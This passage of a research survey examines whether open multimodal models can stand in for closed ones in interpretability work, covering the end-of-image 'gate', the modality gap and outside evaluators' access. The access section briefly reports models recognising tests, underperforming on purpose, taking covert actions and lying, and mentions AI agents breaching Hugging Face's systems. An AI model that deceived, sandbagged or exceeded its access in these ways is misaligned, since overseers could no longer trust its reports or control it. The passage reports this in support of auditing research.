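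where $x_j$ is 1 if a model has feature $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, $\beta_j$ is the effect of that feature, and $\varepsilon$ is chance variation between training runs. A pair of released models gives one equation with several unknown effects. Adding more released models helps little if each brings new differences of its own. When two models share every feature but one, the other terms vanish and only one effect is left to estimate.

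*Project Greenhouse* (2026), an academic group's report on open search agents, makes a related argument for building models rather than just downloading them. It warns that "many lines of investigation will remain closed" to researchers who can't train from scratch. Its argument concerns language models and the need to know their pretraining data. In multimodal research, Shukor and colleagues trained models with and without encoders side by side, but they did so to study how performance scales.

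A matched pair of models could test whether learning text first delays recognition of the dog. Both would train on the same data, but one would start with text alone and the other would get everything mixed from the first step.

Even then, the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, needs care. Developers usually lower it during training, so the text-first model would start training on images when its weights were changing slowly. Raising the rate at that point would avoid this, but the jointly trained model would then need the same increase at the same step.

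Some features cannot be isolated completely. A billion image tokens cover just under a million pictures at 1,024 tokens per picture, but nearly four million at 256. Two models with these input routes can therefore process the same number of image tokens or the same number of pictures, but not both. The researcher would have to run both comparisons, and a difference that appears in only one comparison would be hard to attribute to the input route.

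Each model also needs several copies, because chance alone can move a mechanism to another layer, as it did with Trott's attention heads. If the layer of interest varies between copies with a standard deviation of one layer, and there are $n$ copies of each design, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}}$$

With eight copies of each, the standard error of the difference is half a layer, so a true difference of one layer would be two standard errors from zero. Testing one feature this way takes 16 training runs. The first formula also assumes that effects add up. If learning text first matters only in models that never learn to predict image tokens, detecting this would take eight copies of all four combinations of the two features, or 32 runs.

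This is feasible with small models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Training 32 one-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each would therefore take less than 1% of the computation BAAI needed to pretrain Emu3.5.

Size is also the main weakness of the approach. A billion-parameter model may recognise a dog but be unable to read a complicated chart, so it has no chart-reading mechanism to compare. A difference between two small models might disappear in larger ones, and other differences might appear only in larger models. Researchers can repeat the experiment at three or four sizes and look for a trend, but Muse Spark Open has 816 times as many parameters as a billion-parameter model. Michaelov and colleagues note that a model's internal state can change abruptly when its developer just adds more data of a similar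 kind, so a smooth trend among small models may not continue in larger ones.

Matched models are also not enough to justify a stand-in. Comparing them can show that having an encoder, for example, produces a certain mechanism, but not whether Gemini 3 Pro has an encoder.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review whose contributors include researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reports that most work on internal mechanisms had covered only three model families: convolutional image networks, BERT-based text models and GPT-based text models. Its contributors expected future frontier models to be multimodal by default, and they treat whether conclusions transfer between model families as an open question. They separate this from whether methods transfer. Some methods developed for transformers also work on state space models, a different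 architecture, but the same method can find different mechanisms in the two.

### Getting access to the closed system

A developer's staff can use patching or knockout on its closed models, and Anthropic has published some findings about its own models, but outsiders can't repeat these experiments. Sharkey and colleagues warn that companies publish selectively and often have financial conflicts of interest. The warning is notable because many of the review's contributors work for such companies.

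Structured access would let outsiders run approved analyses without receiving the weights. In 2023, GovAI's *Structured Access for Third Party Research* proposed giving researchers the minimum access their work required. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Black-box access covers only outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as activations or log-probabilities, and white-box access adds gradients and the ability to fine-tune the model. They report that outside evaluators often get only black-box access and little time; two organisations, for example, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

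Some interpretability methods require researchers to change a model's activations as well as read them. Reading is enough to train a probe for "dog", but attention knockout and activation patching require changing the computation while the model runs, so a service that only returned activations would support neither method.

In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo Research and the auditing institute AVERI ask developers to give outside evaluators activations by default whenever there is reason to suspect that a model recognises tests or underperforms on purpose. They also ask any developer with an internal tool for suppressing this recognition to give evaluators an equivalent. Apollo, which tests models for deception, argues that outputs can mislead. In a project with OpenAI, it removed remarks about being tested from the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3, and the rate of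 covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Ordinary users can't edit a closed model's reasoning in this way.

OpenAI has begun a programme that should give outside assessors access to its models' activations. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026), the company announced that Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models from inside. According to the announcement text quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire will "analyze model internals". Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz welcomes the help but thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

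The rest of the programme is narrower than some researchers had hoped. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Critics told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that assessors had narrow remits and no access to the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Apollo's part involves six people for four months, and OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information from its reports. The programme's stated aims are to assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They don't include studying how the models process pictures or sound, so researchers may learn little from the programme about which open model resembles GPT-6.

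Even a model's finished weights can't show when images entered pretraining and how the model's internals changed afterwards. An outsider with inside access could see this from saved checkpoints and training records. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that tests of a final model miss problems that arise earlier in development.

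A technical route would be easier to open to more people. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside a secure enclave, hardware that encrypts data in memory so that even the company operating the machine can't read it. Google didn't have to reveal the model's weights, and the evaluators didn't have to reveal their test questions. But the evaluators received aggregate scores and no activations. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 proposal, would add an interface for internal signals and filter everything that leaves the enclave. A researcher might then run a probe at every layer and receive only each probe's accuracy. The enclave technology is ready for use, according to the proposal, but someone still has to build and test the interface.

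Developers have a reason to insist on such filters. Charnock and colleagues point out that an outsider may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture from log-probabilities alone. Researchers need those facts to choose a stand-in, but developers regard them as trade secrets.

### Why researchers use stand-ins anyway

Researchers who use stand-ins can reply that questions about closed systems would go unstudied if everyone waited for access. They rarely say this outright, but their practice implies it. Even research on access depends on open models. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) wanted to measure how much access an auditor needs to detect lies by a language model. They needed full access to vary it from reply text to the deepest layers, so they used open-weight models from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

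Researchers gave an auditor's lie detector a model's reply, then its word probabilities, then its hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output. The first hidden layer mattered most. Further layers didn't always help with kinds of lie that the detector hadn't seen in training. This suggests that a developer could help auditors detect lies considerably better by exposing very little of its closed model, provided that the model behaves like the four open ones. But tracing how a model gets from a picture of a dog to the word "dog" would require access to many more layers.

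Stand-ins can also help researchers make better use of limited access to closed models. Goyal and colleagues recount that after OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face's systems, the only external investigators were three researchers who had six days and couldn't query the main model involved. A team with six days inside Google would do better if it arrived with working code and a specific prediction. For example, if it had already found the layers where sound and pictures begin to mix in Gemma 4 12B, it could test for a similar transition in Gemini.

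The reply justifies doing the research, but it doesn't make the conclusions about closed systems more likely to be true. Someone who finds a mechanism in LLaVA and attributes it to "multimodal models" may lead readers to think the question about Gemini is settled, and may weaken the case for giving researchers the access they need to test it.

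## Does the training route change how image content reaches text?

The case for studying Chameleon depends on the assumption that learning words and pictures together changes how a network works internally. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra et al.) provides the most direct evidence for this. In Chameleon and Emu3, information about a picture reached the text largely through one position, the end-of-image token. In four adapted models, it reached the text through many image positions. The result is strong for Chameleon and weaker for Emu3. The study doesn't establish that the training route caused the difference, because the two groups of models also differ in other ways.

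### One token between picture and text

Two of the adapted models, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Pixtral-12B, return only text. The other two, Janus-1.3B and VILA-U, also produce images. (LLaVA-OneVision is a different model from LLaVA-1.5, which most of the work on late alignment used.)

A position can carry image content to the text only if the text attends to it and it holds information about the picture. Serra and colleagues measured the two separately. For attention, they used 10,000 animal photographs, each followed by "This animal is a". At layer $l$, the share of the text's attention to the image part of the prompt that goes to position $j$ is

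$$f_j^l = \frac{1}{C\,|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\;\sum_{i>N} A_{i,j}^{l,h}$$

where $A_{i,j}^{l,h}$ is the attention weight from text position $i$ to position $j$ in head $h$, $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of heads, $N$ is the position of the end-of-image token, and $C$ makes the shares add up to one.

In Chameleon-7B, the end-of-image token received 40–50% of this attention in layers 2 to 6 and stayed above 15–20% in the second half of the network. In Emu3, the token received at least 30–40% after layer 10. In LLaVA-OneVision, it received 10–20% up to layer 13 and less than 10% afterwards.

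Chameleon-7B's last image token received even more attention, 66–86% in the middle and final layers. But attention alone can mislead, so to see what each position held, the team computed the neighbourhood overlap, the average share of a picture's 30 nearest neighbours in the residual stream that show the same animal.

The overlap at Chameleon-7B's end-of-image token rose above 0.4 after the first few layers and stayed high, and at Emu3's it exceeded 0.25. At Chameleon's last image token, the overlap stayed near zero despite all the attention that token received. Chameleon's other image tokens held some information about the animal at first but gradually lost it after layer 10. In LLaVA-OneVision, by contrast, the overlap stayed above 0.4 at the image tokens and fell from about 0.2 to below 0.1 at the end-of-image token.

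Janus shows why these two measures aren't enough. Its end-of-image token carried strong information about the animal from the earliest layers, but the model didn't need it.

### Blocking the token and replacing it

The team used attention knockout to test which tokens were needed. In one run they stopped the text from attending to the end-of-image token, and in another from attending to all the image tokens before it. Each score in the table covers 2,000 examples. VQAv2 measures short answers to questions about photographs, and MS-COCO measures how similar captions are to human-written ones. A dash marks a missing result.

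| Model | VQAv2, intact | End-of-image token blocked | Image tokens blocked | MS-COCO, intact | End-of-image token blocked | Image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Chameleon-34B | 0.59 | 0.39 | – | 0.47 | 0.01 | – |
| Emu3 (modified) | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
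| Pixtral | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Janus | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| VILA-U | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.02 |

On the animal prompts, blocking the end-of-image token cut the neighbourhood overlap at Chameleon-7B's output from 0.46 to 0.01. Blocking all the image tokens left it at 0.47. In the second run, the end-of-image token could still attend to the image, so the text could get the animal's identity from that token without attending to the image itself.

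Next the team used activation patching to see whether the token could change an answer as well as support one. They formed ten pairs of animals, one of them a Siberian husky and a proboscis monkey, with 100 photographs of each animal. While the model processed a husky, for example, they replaced the vector at its end-of-image token with the one from a monkey photograph. They then compared the model's predictions with those it makes for the monkey:

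$$\text{similarity} = \sum_{v}\min\left(q_v,\,p_v\right)$$

where $q_v$ and $p_v$ are the probabilities of word $v$ in the patched run and the monkey run. Identical predictions score 1.

Similarity rose sharply with patching beyond about 30% of the network's depth, peaking at 0.86 in both Chameleon models and 0.70 in Emu3. The second animal became more probable than the first, though not necessarily the model's top answer, in about 90% of cases for Chameleon and 75% for Emu3. The same patching had no measurable effect in LLaVA-OneVision.

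Finally, they showed that training can remove the dependence. They fine-tuned Chameleon-7B and Emu3 on 15,000 examples while blocking the text's access to the end-of-image token. Performance with the token blocked rose towards the normal level, and performance with nothing blocked stayed roughly constant. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples left the dependence in place. So the models' reliance on one token is a result of how they happened to be trained, not a requirement of the architecture or the image codes, and a developer could undo it without noticing.

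### What the knockout scores support

Serra and colleagues state that blocking all the image tokens does less damage than blocking the end-of-image token in both Chameleon and Emu3. Their results for Emu3 on VQAv2 contradict this, since the score falls to 0.42 when all the image tokens are blocked and to 0.48 when the end-of-image token is blocked. They also say that blocking the end-of-image token lowers Emu3's scores by roughly 50% across tasks. The drop is close to that for captioning (48% on MS-COCO and 55% on Flickr30k), but it is only 16% on VQAv2.

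Emu3 may use different routes for different questions. Naming an animal or writing a one-sentence caption needs only a summary of the picture, which one vector can hold. VQAv2 also contains questions about details, such as the colour of a small object, and the text positions may have to read these from the image positions. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) supports the general idea, finding that another model, Qwen3-VL-4B, routes image content differently depending on the task and even the wording of the prompt.

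Chameleon-7B has a second important position, the last image token. Blocking only that token lowered the MS-COCO score from 0.48 to 0.32 and the VQAv2 score from 0.51 to 0.42, which is most of the drop caused by blocking all 1,024 image tokens. The team nevertheless concludes that no special position except the end-of-image token matters much. In Chameleon-34B the last image token hardly matters, so "a single gate" describes the larger model better than the smaller one.

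VQAv2 scores are also hard to interpret without knowing how well each model guesses without the image. Pixtral and VILA-U still scored 0.37 and 0.39 with their image tokens blocked, even though their captions became worthless, so much of a VQAv2 score can come from the question alone. If Emu3 guesses about as well, its score of 0.42 means blocking the image tokens removed nearly everything the picture contributed. LLaVA-OneVision and Janus scored zero, which is lower than a model would score by answering "yes" to everything, so the intervention probably disrupted their output as well as hiding the picture.

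*Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) found that removing image tokens early hurt captioning badly in every model tested but affected single-token answers less. The difference between Chameleon's 0.04 on captions and 0.25 on questions may therefore come as much from the tasks as from the gate. Comparing models on the same task avoids this problem.

Emu3's scores come from a version the team had fine-tuned on 150,000 instruction examples, plus 37,500 from the VQAv2 and MS-COCO training sets. Ordinary fine-tuning didn't remove the gate in the team's later experiment, which is somewhat reassuring, but that result doesn't establish whether BAAI's unspecialised checkpoint, Emu3-Stage1, has an equally strong gate.

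Knockout can also miss a route that a model normally uses. Salazar and colleagues found that when they blocked Qwen3-VL's usual route, the model could switch to another and keep its accuracy. So the adapted models might still normally use the end-of-image token, even though blocking it had no effect. Patching rules this out for LLaVA-OneVision: if the model normally read the animal from that token, putting a monkey's vector there should have shifted the answer, and it didn't. The problem hardly applies to Chameleon, because its collapse under knockout shows that no other route could make up for the blocked one.

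### Three differences that come together

Serra and colleagues suggest that three causes together explain why a gate forms in Chameleon and Emu3 but not in the other models: training from scratch on text and images, learning to generate images, and a tokenizer whose codes describe local appearance instead of meaning. Chameleon and Emu3 both have all three features.

The grid below sorts the tested models by these features. Raw patches have their own column because they are as low-level as Chameleon's codes but continuous. VILA-U turns images into discrete codes, but builds them from the features of an encoder trained with text, so it is in the last column.

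| Training and output | Low-level discrete codes | Raw patches | Encoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, generates images | **Gate:** Chameleon, Emu3 | untested | untested |
| From scratch, text output only | untested | untested | untested |
| Adapted, generates images | untested | untested | **No gate:** Janus, VILA-U |
| Adapted, text output only | untested | untested | **No gate:** LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral |

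The study fills three of twelve cells. The other nine could each turn out either way, so $2^9 = 512$ complete grids fit the evidence. In one of them, the gate appears whenever a model trains from scratch. In another, it appears whenever the input is low-level codes, even in a model that began as a text model. The study rules out one simple explanation, that generating images is enough, because Janus and VILA-U do so without a gate. (Janus reads and generates images through separate pathways, which makes VILA-U the better counterexample.)

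The suggested causes could work together. Chameleon has to predict the next image code at every image position. Its codes describe local appearance, so a concept such as "dog" is of little use in the later layers at those positions. The end-of-image token comes after the whole picture and has no image code to predict, which makes it well suited to storing a summary. In VILA-U, predicting the next code may require knowing what the picture shows, so keeping that information at the image positions would help. This account fits all six models, but nobody has tested it.

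Chameleon also differs in a fourth way that the team doesn't list. Its image positions can attend only to earlier ones, whereas an encoder has usually compared all the patches with one another before the language model starts. One-way attention over unprocessed image tokens could favour a summary at the end of the image, whatever the training route.

Testing a model that was adapted from a text model but uses low-level image codes would separate the effect of training history from the effect of input type. Emu3.5 comes close, since it began as the text model Qwen3 and generates images from discrete codes. Finding a gate in Emu3.5 would show that a model can develop one without being trained from scratch. Finding no gate would be harder to interpret, because BAAI trained Emu3.5's tokenizer to capture some of the meaning in an image encoder's features, so either the tokenizer or the training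 history could be the reason.

### Models trained from scratch on continuous inputs

The second row matters most for research on current closed systems. Gemini 3 Pro returns only text, and it probably learned from several modalities during pretraining. Serra and colleagues name models with continuous inputs as a gap in their study, and no work published since then seems to have tested such a model for the gate.

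Suitable models exist. *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes the standard recipe, which is to train one model from scratch on interleaved text and continuous image patches, with the loss computed only on text. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) used raw patches and a text-only loss in four small models with 158 million to 1.04 billion non-embedding parameters. Among released models, Gemma 4 12B fits best because Google trained it from scratch on raw patches and it outputs only text.

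Ogata and Nakashima (2026), in *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, came closest to filling the cell. They showed 124 pictures to Gemma 4 12B and Chameleon and asked whether the subject of each was alive. They added strong noise to the vectors at the image positions, one layer at a time. In Chameleon, noise at any layer up to 7 reduced accuracy to 64.5%, the score a model would get by always giving the more common answer. Accuracy recovered as they moved the noise from layer 8 to layer 11. In Gemma, which has 48 layers, noise was just as harmful up to layer 22, and accuracy recovered when they added it at layers 23 and 24.

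The Chameleon result agrees well with *The Narrow Gate*. Chameleon's image tokens lose information about the animal after layer 10, and patching the end-of-image token starts to work at about the same depth. In Gemma, the image content leaves the image positions about halfway through the network, compared with a third of the way in Chameleon. The experiment doesn't show whether the content moves to the end-of-image token, to the words of the question, or straight to the position that produces the answer.

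Harwath and colleagues found signs of combined information in Inkling-Small's boundary tokens, which suggests something like a gate. They didn't block those tokens, though, and it isn't clear when images were first added to the model's training.

In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained two matched series of models that would suit a controlled test. One series takes raw patches and the other uses a pretrained encoder. Both have models with up to 44 billion parameters and were trained with the loss computed only on text. In the 8-billion-parameter model with raw patches, image positions received 22% of the attention at layer 12 early in training. After a sudden drop in the loss, they received 65%, close to the level in the model with an encoder. The paper proposes that image positions learn only when text attends to them, and that text ignores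 them until they become useful.

High attention to image positions doesn't rule out a gate in these models, because Chameleon's text also attends heavily to its last image token. Chen and colleagues didn't report attention to the end-of-image token separately. They also trained a second raw-patch series whose image positions attend only to earlier positions, as Chameleon's do. A knockout test on both versions would show whether one-way attention produces the gate.

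Qwen3.5 could fill the neighbouring cell, for models with encoder features, if Alibaba trained it on images from the start. *Which Computations Drive Visual-to-Text Transfer?* (2026) measured how image content enters the text in Qwen3.5 and LLaVA-1.5. The experiment takes two pictures that give different answers to the same question. The model processes the first up to layer $k$. The researchers then swap in the second picture's image vectors, keep the text vectors, and let the model finish. Whatever still favours the first answer, $C_k$, must already have reached the text. Each layer's contribution is

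$$\Delta_k = C_k - C_{k-1}$$

and the contributions add up exactly to the picture's whole effect on the answer.

Two layers supplied 83% of the effect in Qwen3.5-0.8B and 71% in Qwen3.5-4B. Three supplied 72% in LLaVA-1.5-7B, an adapted model. Both kinds of model therefore concentrate the transfer in a few layers. In Qwen3.5-4B, the two largest contributors are among the quarter of layers that use ordinary attention, so the model's design may explain some of the concentration. The method sorts positions only into image and text, so it can't show whether the transfer is also concentrated in the end-of-image token. Researchers could test this by swapping that token's vector separately.

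The direct test on Gemma 4 12B would repeat the original knockout and patching experiments, with two precautions. First, the picture should be small enough to fit within the attention range. Most of Gemma's layers let a token attend only to nearby positions, and the end-of-image token is always close to the question. With a large picture, the question tokens might rely on that token only because they can't reach most of the patches. Second, the test should check whether image information concentrates in other tokens. *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?* (2026) found that useful features gathered in three image tokens at fixed positions, and that the text tokens drew on them there.

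Studying only short answers could also oversimplify how image content reaches text. Serra and colleagues suggest that a model with a gate could discard its image tokens early to save memory. In Qwen3.5-4B, removing them after the transfer to the prompt was nearly complete lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points on mathematics questions that required written reasoning. *Which Computations Drive Visual-to-Text Transfer?* attributes the loss to the model still needing to look up details, such as the numbers in a table, as it writes new words. Keeping the image vectors readable, without updating them further, restored nearly all the lost accuracy.

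### How far apart images and text lie

Besides the gate, the two groups also differ in their modality gap, the separation between image and text vectors. Serra and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between image and text vectors from 10,000 pairs of pictures and captions. This similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In Chameleon, the median stayed below 0.10 at every layer. Emu3's median started at about 0.2 and fell to zero, while LLaVA-OneVision's rose from 0.2 to 0.5. When they clustered the vectors, every cluster in Chameleon and Emu3 contained only one modality, while some clusters in the late layers of the adapted models contained both.

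Gemma 4 12B was also trained from scratch, so it should show the same separation if that training is the cause. Ogata and Nakashima compared the 20 main directions of variation in its image vectors with the 20 in its text vectors. The overlap, which is 1 for identical sets of directions, rose from 0.06 at the first layer, about what random directions would give, to 0.53 at layer 19, then fell again. In Chameleon, it never rose above 0.09. A model trained from scratch can therefore bring images close to text, at least in some of its layers. This is the best evidence so far against training history as the sole cause of the gap, but it compares only two models, which also differ in size, data, input and output.

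The gap doesn't have a single explanation in adapted models either. Shanbhag and colleagues attribute it to the meaning that image vectors already carry when they leave the encoder. In PaliGemma-3B, they replaced some image vectors with the vectors of the most similar words and found that this increased the model's attention to those positions. Their explanation doesn't fit Chameleon, which has a larger gap even though it has no such encoder and its image vectors reveal little about the subject at the first layer.

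A large gap between image and text representations doesn't show how much the separation matters. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) examined CLIP and SigLIP, whose encoders many adapted models use. A single direction accounted for at least 94% of the difference between the average image and the average text. Removing it improved performance on some tasks and reduced it on others. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that shifting Chameleon's activations along the corresponding direction changed its answers to reasoning questions. The answers changed even when the researchers had computed the direction from images of random pixels, so it seems to represent images in general rather than any particular content.

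Some researchers use "modality gap" in another sense, as in *TokenSwap* (2026), where it means the accuracy a model loses when pictures replace words in a question. That loss was 13.5 percentage points for one replacement and about 20 for more. A model with a large gap in one sense could have a small gap in the other.

### Adapted models are not one kind

*The Narrow Gate* groups its four adapted models together, and none is a Qwen-VL model. Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026), in *Through the LENS*, compared LLaVA-1.5-7B with Qwen3-VL-8B and found that images and text come together at different depths in the two models.

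Their method, LENS, looks for local neighbourhoods instead of measuring one overall angle. It describes each vector $x$ in the residual stream as

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre of neighbourhood $k$, the ten columns of $W_k$ are the main directions in which its members vary, $z$ says how far $x$ lies along each, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. They fitted 8,192 neighbourhoods at each of three layers, using equal numbers of image and text vectors. A neighbourhood counts as mixed if neither images nor text make up 80% of its members.

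| Model | Mixed, early layer | Mixed, middle layer | Mixed, late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0 (layer 8) | 55 (layer 16) | 472 (layer 29) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 464 (layer 9) | 61 (layer 18) | 128 (layer 27) |

LLaVA mixes image and text gradually and late, while Qwen3-VL mixes them early, partly separates them and then partly recombines them. Mixed neighbourhoods can be quite specific. For example, one in Qwen3-VL contained both image patches showing polar bears and words from captions about them. But mixed neighbourhoods never make up more than 6% of the total, so image and text stay mostly separate in both models.

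The pattern held when the team varied the 80% threshold between 70% and 90%. They also varied the number and complexity of the neighbourhoods, but only for LLaVA. Three layers give only a rough curve, and the late layers are at different relative depths. Layer 29 is about 90% of the way through LLaVA, while layer 27 is 75% of the way through Qwen3-VL, and Qwen3-VL might mix more in its remaining layers.

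Kachko and colleagues link Qwen3-VL's early mixing to the encoder features that DeepStack adds, but they didn't test this by switching those features off. In Du and colleagues' colour test, changing those features altered no answers, which gives some reason to doubt the link. Qwen3-VL's much longer visual training could also explain the early mixing. Applying LENS to Qwen2.5-VL would help to distinguish these explanations, because that model had extensive visual training but doesn't use DeepStack.

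Images and text can influence each other even when they occupy separate neighbourhoods. At layer 8 of LLaVA, where no neighbourhood is mixed, Kachko and colleagues moved image vectors towards the centre of a neighbourhood made up mostly of text. The model then wrote about that neighbourhood's topic. The median score for relevance and fluency, at the best strength for each topic, was 1.24 out of 2, compared with 1.31 for moves towards an image neighbourhood. In the late layers, changing image vectors had little effect in either model, probably because the relevant image information had already passed to the text.

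LENS also shows that cosine similarity can miss shared content. The team tried to match 1,000 photographs, written class names and pictures of those names with one another. In several middle-layer tests, comparing the vectors directly found the right match less than 1% of the time, while comparing their positions within neighbourhoods found it more than 27% of the time. Chameleon's images and words might also share more than their nearly perpendicular vectors suggest, and applying LENS to Chameleon would be a simple way to test this.

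The route can also vary within one adapted model. When Salazar and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-4B to name an object, patching the image vectors changed the answer even in late layers, while patching the question's words had no effect. Neither group included special tokens. With an end-of-image gate, late changes to the image vectors would have had no effect, so the model evidently has no such gate for this task. When they asked where one object was relative to another, the information moved into the question's words in the middle layers. Adding a list of possible answers also shifted object naming towards this route through the question's words.

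A researcher therefore can't infer from the training route alone whether Gemini uses a gate when it reads a dog photograph. A gate formed in Chameleon, but Qwen3-VL is a capable model without one. For jointly pretrained models that return only text, the most useful next step is to run the knockout test on Gemma 4 12B, since the test needs only public weights.

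## Does producing images or speech change the internals?

Gemini 3 Pro outputs only text, so a text-output model such as Gemma 4 12B matches it in that respect. GPT-4o also generates images and speech, and Gemini 3.5 Live Translate generates speech. A text-output model could still stand in for these two systems if they generate images and speech in separate components, or if learning to generate them doesn't change how the systems process inputs and produce text. Learning to generate images doesn't by itself create an end-of-image gate, since Janus generates images and has none, but it could change the internals in other ways.

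### Designs that draw

*Janus-Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the architecture shared by DeepSeek's Janus and Janus-Pro. One transformer both reads and draws pictures, but they enter it in different forms. To read the dog photograph, the model uses an image encoder and an adaptor, which acts as a projector. To draw a dog, it uses discrete image tokens instead. The transformer reads the request, and a separate output layer picks one of 16,384 codes for the first patch. A second adaptor turns that code into a vector, which goes back into the transformer for the next choice. After 576 codes, a decoder produces a picture of 384 by 384 pixels.

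Drawing may require little change to a text model. In the first training stage, DeepSeek froze the language model and trained only the adaptors and the image output layer. After this stage, the model could already draw reasonable images from category names. DeepSeek later updated the transformer, but it was also teaching the model to read images at the time, so any change might not come from drawing alone.

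ByteDance's BAGEL draws by diffusion. In training, it receives a compressed picture, $z$, mixed with random noise, $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,z + t\,\epsilon$$

The model learns to predict $\epsilon - z$, the direction from the picture to the noise. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise at $t=1$ and takes small steps in the opposite direction until it reaches the picture at $t=0$.

BAGEL has two full sets of transformer weights, both copied from the text model Qwen2.5 (Deng, Zhu et al., 2025, *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*). One set processes text and the features an encoder extracts from photographs, while the other processes compressed images, including the one BAGEL is generating. The two sets exchange information only through shared attention at every layer. In a trial with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, this arrangement beat both a single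 shared set and a version that duplicated only the MLPs, most clearly at image generation. The MLP version also had about twice the original parameters, so size alone doesn't explain the result. Deng and colleagues suggest that understanding and generating images push the weights toward different values.

Show-o2 also combines next-word prediction with a diffusion-like method, but uses one set of weights for words and images. *The Elephant in the Question* (Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that Tencent's HunyuanImage-3.0 does the same.

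### Designs that speak

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni use two networks to produce a spoken reply. The Thinker takes in text, images and sound and writes the reply, which the Talker turns into discrete audio tokens. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the Talker received the Thinker's hidden vectors for the text. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) explains that the newer Talker gets the written words instead, along with the Thinker's audio and visual features. One reason for the change was to let a safety filter or search tool edit the words before the Talker says them.

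The change matters for interpretability. If a researcher finds a feature for "apologetic" at the positions where Qwen3-Omni's Thinker writes its reply, that feature can affect the voice only by changing the words. In Qwen2.5-Omni, such a feature could also reach the Talker directly.

The Thinker in Qwen3-Omni has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token, and the Talker has a tenth as many. Qwen3.5-Omni keeps the split between Thinker and Talker at a much larger scale, but it is available only through an API, according to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026).

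Moshi models speech more directly. It handles three streams at once: the user's speech, its own speech, and a running text version of what it is saying. According to *RetroThinker* (2026), a Temporal Transformer reads all three streams at each step and predicts the next piece of text. A Depth Transformer then uses that output to predict the audio tokens for Moshi's speech. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) puts the Temporal Transformer at 7 billion parameters. Moshi's developers first trained this transformer on text alone, so Moshi is an adapted model, like Janus-Pro and BAGEL.

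| Model | What understanding and generation share | What is separate for generation |
|---|---|---|
| Janus, Janus-Pro | the whole transformer | image tokenizer, adaptor and output layer |
| Show-o2 | the whole transformer | diffusion-like output method |
| BAGEL | attention between two sets of weights | a full set of transformer weights |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | the Thinker's hidden vectors, passed to the Talker | the Talker |
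| Qwen3-Omni | the Thinker's audio and visual features, and its written text | the Talker |
| Moshi | the Temporal Transformer | the Depth Transformer |

### Do reading and drawing share features?

No published study appears to have traced a circuit (a set of connected components) that one of these models uses both to recognise a dog and to draw one. The nearest evidence concerns text and drawing. Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro took the vector at one word of a question and inserted it into a drawing request, in place of "thing" in "a photo of a thing". The model's own image generator then drew whatever it could read from the vector. Because vectors differ between layers, they first rescaled it:

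$$v = \mu_R + s_R\,\frac{D\,(h-\mu_\ell)}{\lVert D\,(h-\mu_\ell)\rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the word's vector at layer $\ell$, and $\mu_\ell$ and $\mu_R$ are the average vectors at that layer and at layer $R$, where the vector is inserted. $D$ scales each coordinate to its usual spread at layer $R$, and $s_R$ sets the vector's distance from the average to its usual value.

One question was which continent the biggest land animal lives on. The vector at "animal" produced an elephant, although neither the question nor the answer, "Africa", mentioned elephants. The concept could also disappear before the last layer. Just before Show-o2 answered, its vectors produced the unnamed object for 11 of 15 questions at layer 24 and for none at layer 27.

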